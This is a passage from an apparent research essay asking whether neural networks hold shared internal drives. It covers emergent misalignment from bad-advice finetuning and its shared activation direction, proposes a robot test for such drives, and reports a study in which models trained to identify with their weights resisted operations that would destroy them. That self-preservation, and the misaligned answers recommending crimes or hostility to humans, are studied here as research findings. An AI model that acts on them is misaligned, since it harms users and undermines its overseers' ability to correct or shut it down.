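| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three common heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. The results come from only nine prompts, and some overlap is likely because the copies started from the same model. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other components must contribute to it.

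Li and colleagues found limits to the shared direction. In one model, the direction from medical training had a cosine of 0.77 with the direction from financial training, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. Rewriting the medical advice as code made it much less effective at causing misalignment. So misalignment may have one common cause across several kinds of bad advice, but not across every kind of harmful training.

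Even where the interventions work, calling the shared cause a drive would be premature. Some misaligned answers recommend crimes and others express hostility to humans. A tendency to answer like a malicious character could produce both kinds of answer without being directed at any particular outcome.

### A test for a shared drive

If a network has a shared drive, changing one internal representation should change the same behaviour under several goals, including a goal the network never trained on. For the battery-collecting robot, the test could go as follows:

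1. Use some of the robot's training goals to find a pattern of activity that seems to control battery collecting.
2. Strengthen or weaken that pattern, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.
3. Measure how many batteries the robot collects under its other training goals and under a new one, in rooms where batteries are useful and in rooms where they are not.
4. Check whether the robot can still see a battery and fetch one when that is its goal.

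Testing the robot on an untrained goal helps rule out separate habits, each tied to a training goal. Rooms with useless batteries distinguish a drive from sensible planning. The final check is necessary because a robot that could no longer see batteries would stop collecting them under every goal. If weakening the pattern stops the robot from collecting useless batteries but it can still fetch one when asked, a shared drive is the most likely explanation. The robot might still collect useful batteries, since it could plan to get them.

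The rooms should also vary in ways unrelated to batteries. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and they suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goals the agents pursue. An apparent drive could be a response to such a feature. Brown and Young's maze agents carried preferences from one goal to the next, but showing that a drive is shared would require changing such a preference inside the network.

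The emergent misalignment experiments meet part of this test, because changing one direction affected answers on subjects that the harmful training didn't cover. But an effect across subjects doesn't establish a shared goal, and the experiments don't show the models pursuing a common outcome when doing so didn't help with the task.

Evidence from changing behaviour through training is less conclusive. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with one thing, such as their weights or the current running copy, using text that contained no preferences or actions. Models that learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would destroy those weights. But the training did not make models more protective in general. Of 20 changes in how often they rejected threats to things they had not learned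 to identify with, 14 were decreases.

This counts against a general increase in self-protection, but not against a shared disposition to protect whatever the model identifies with. Training could have changed what that disposition protects without changing its strength. That would also explain the decreases better than a new habit of protecting one thing would. To test this, researchers could look for a representation of the protective response in one of these models and weaken it in the others. If the disposition is shared, each model should become less protective of what it identifies with, whether that is its weights or the current copy.
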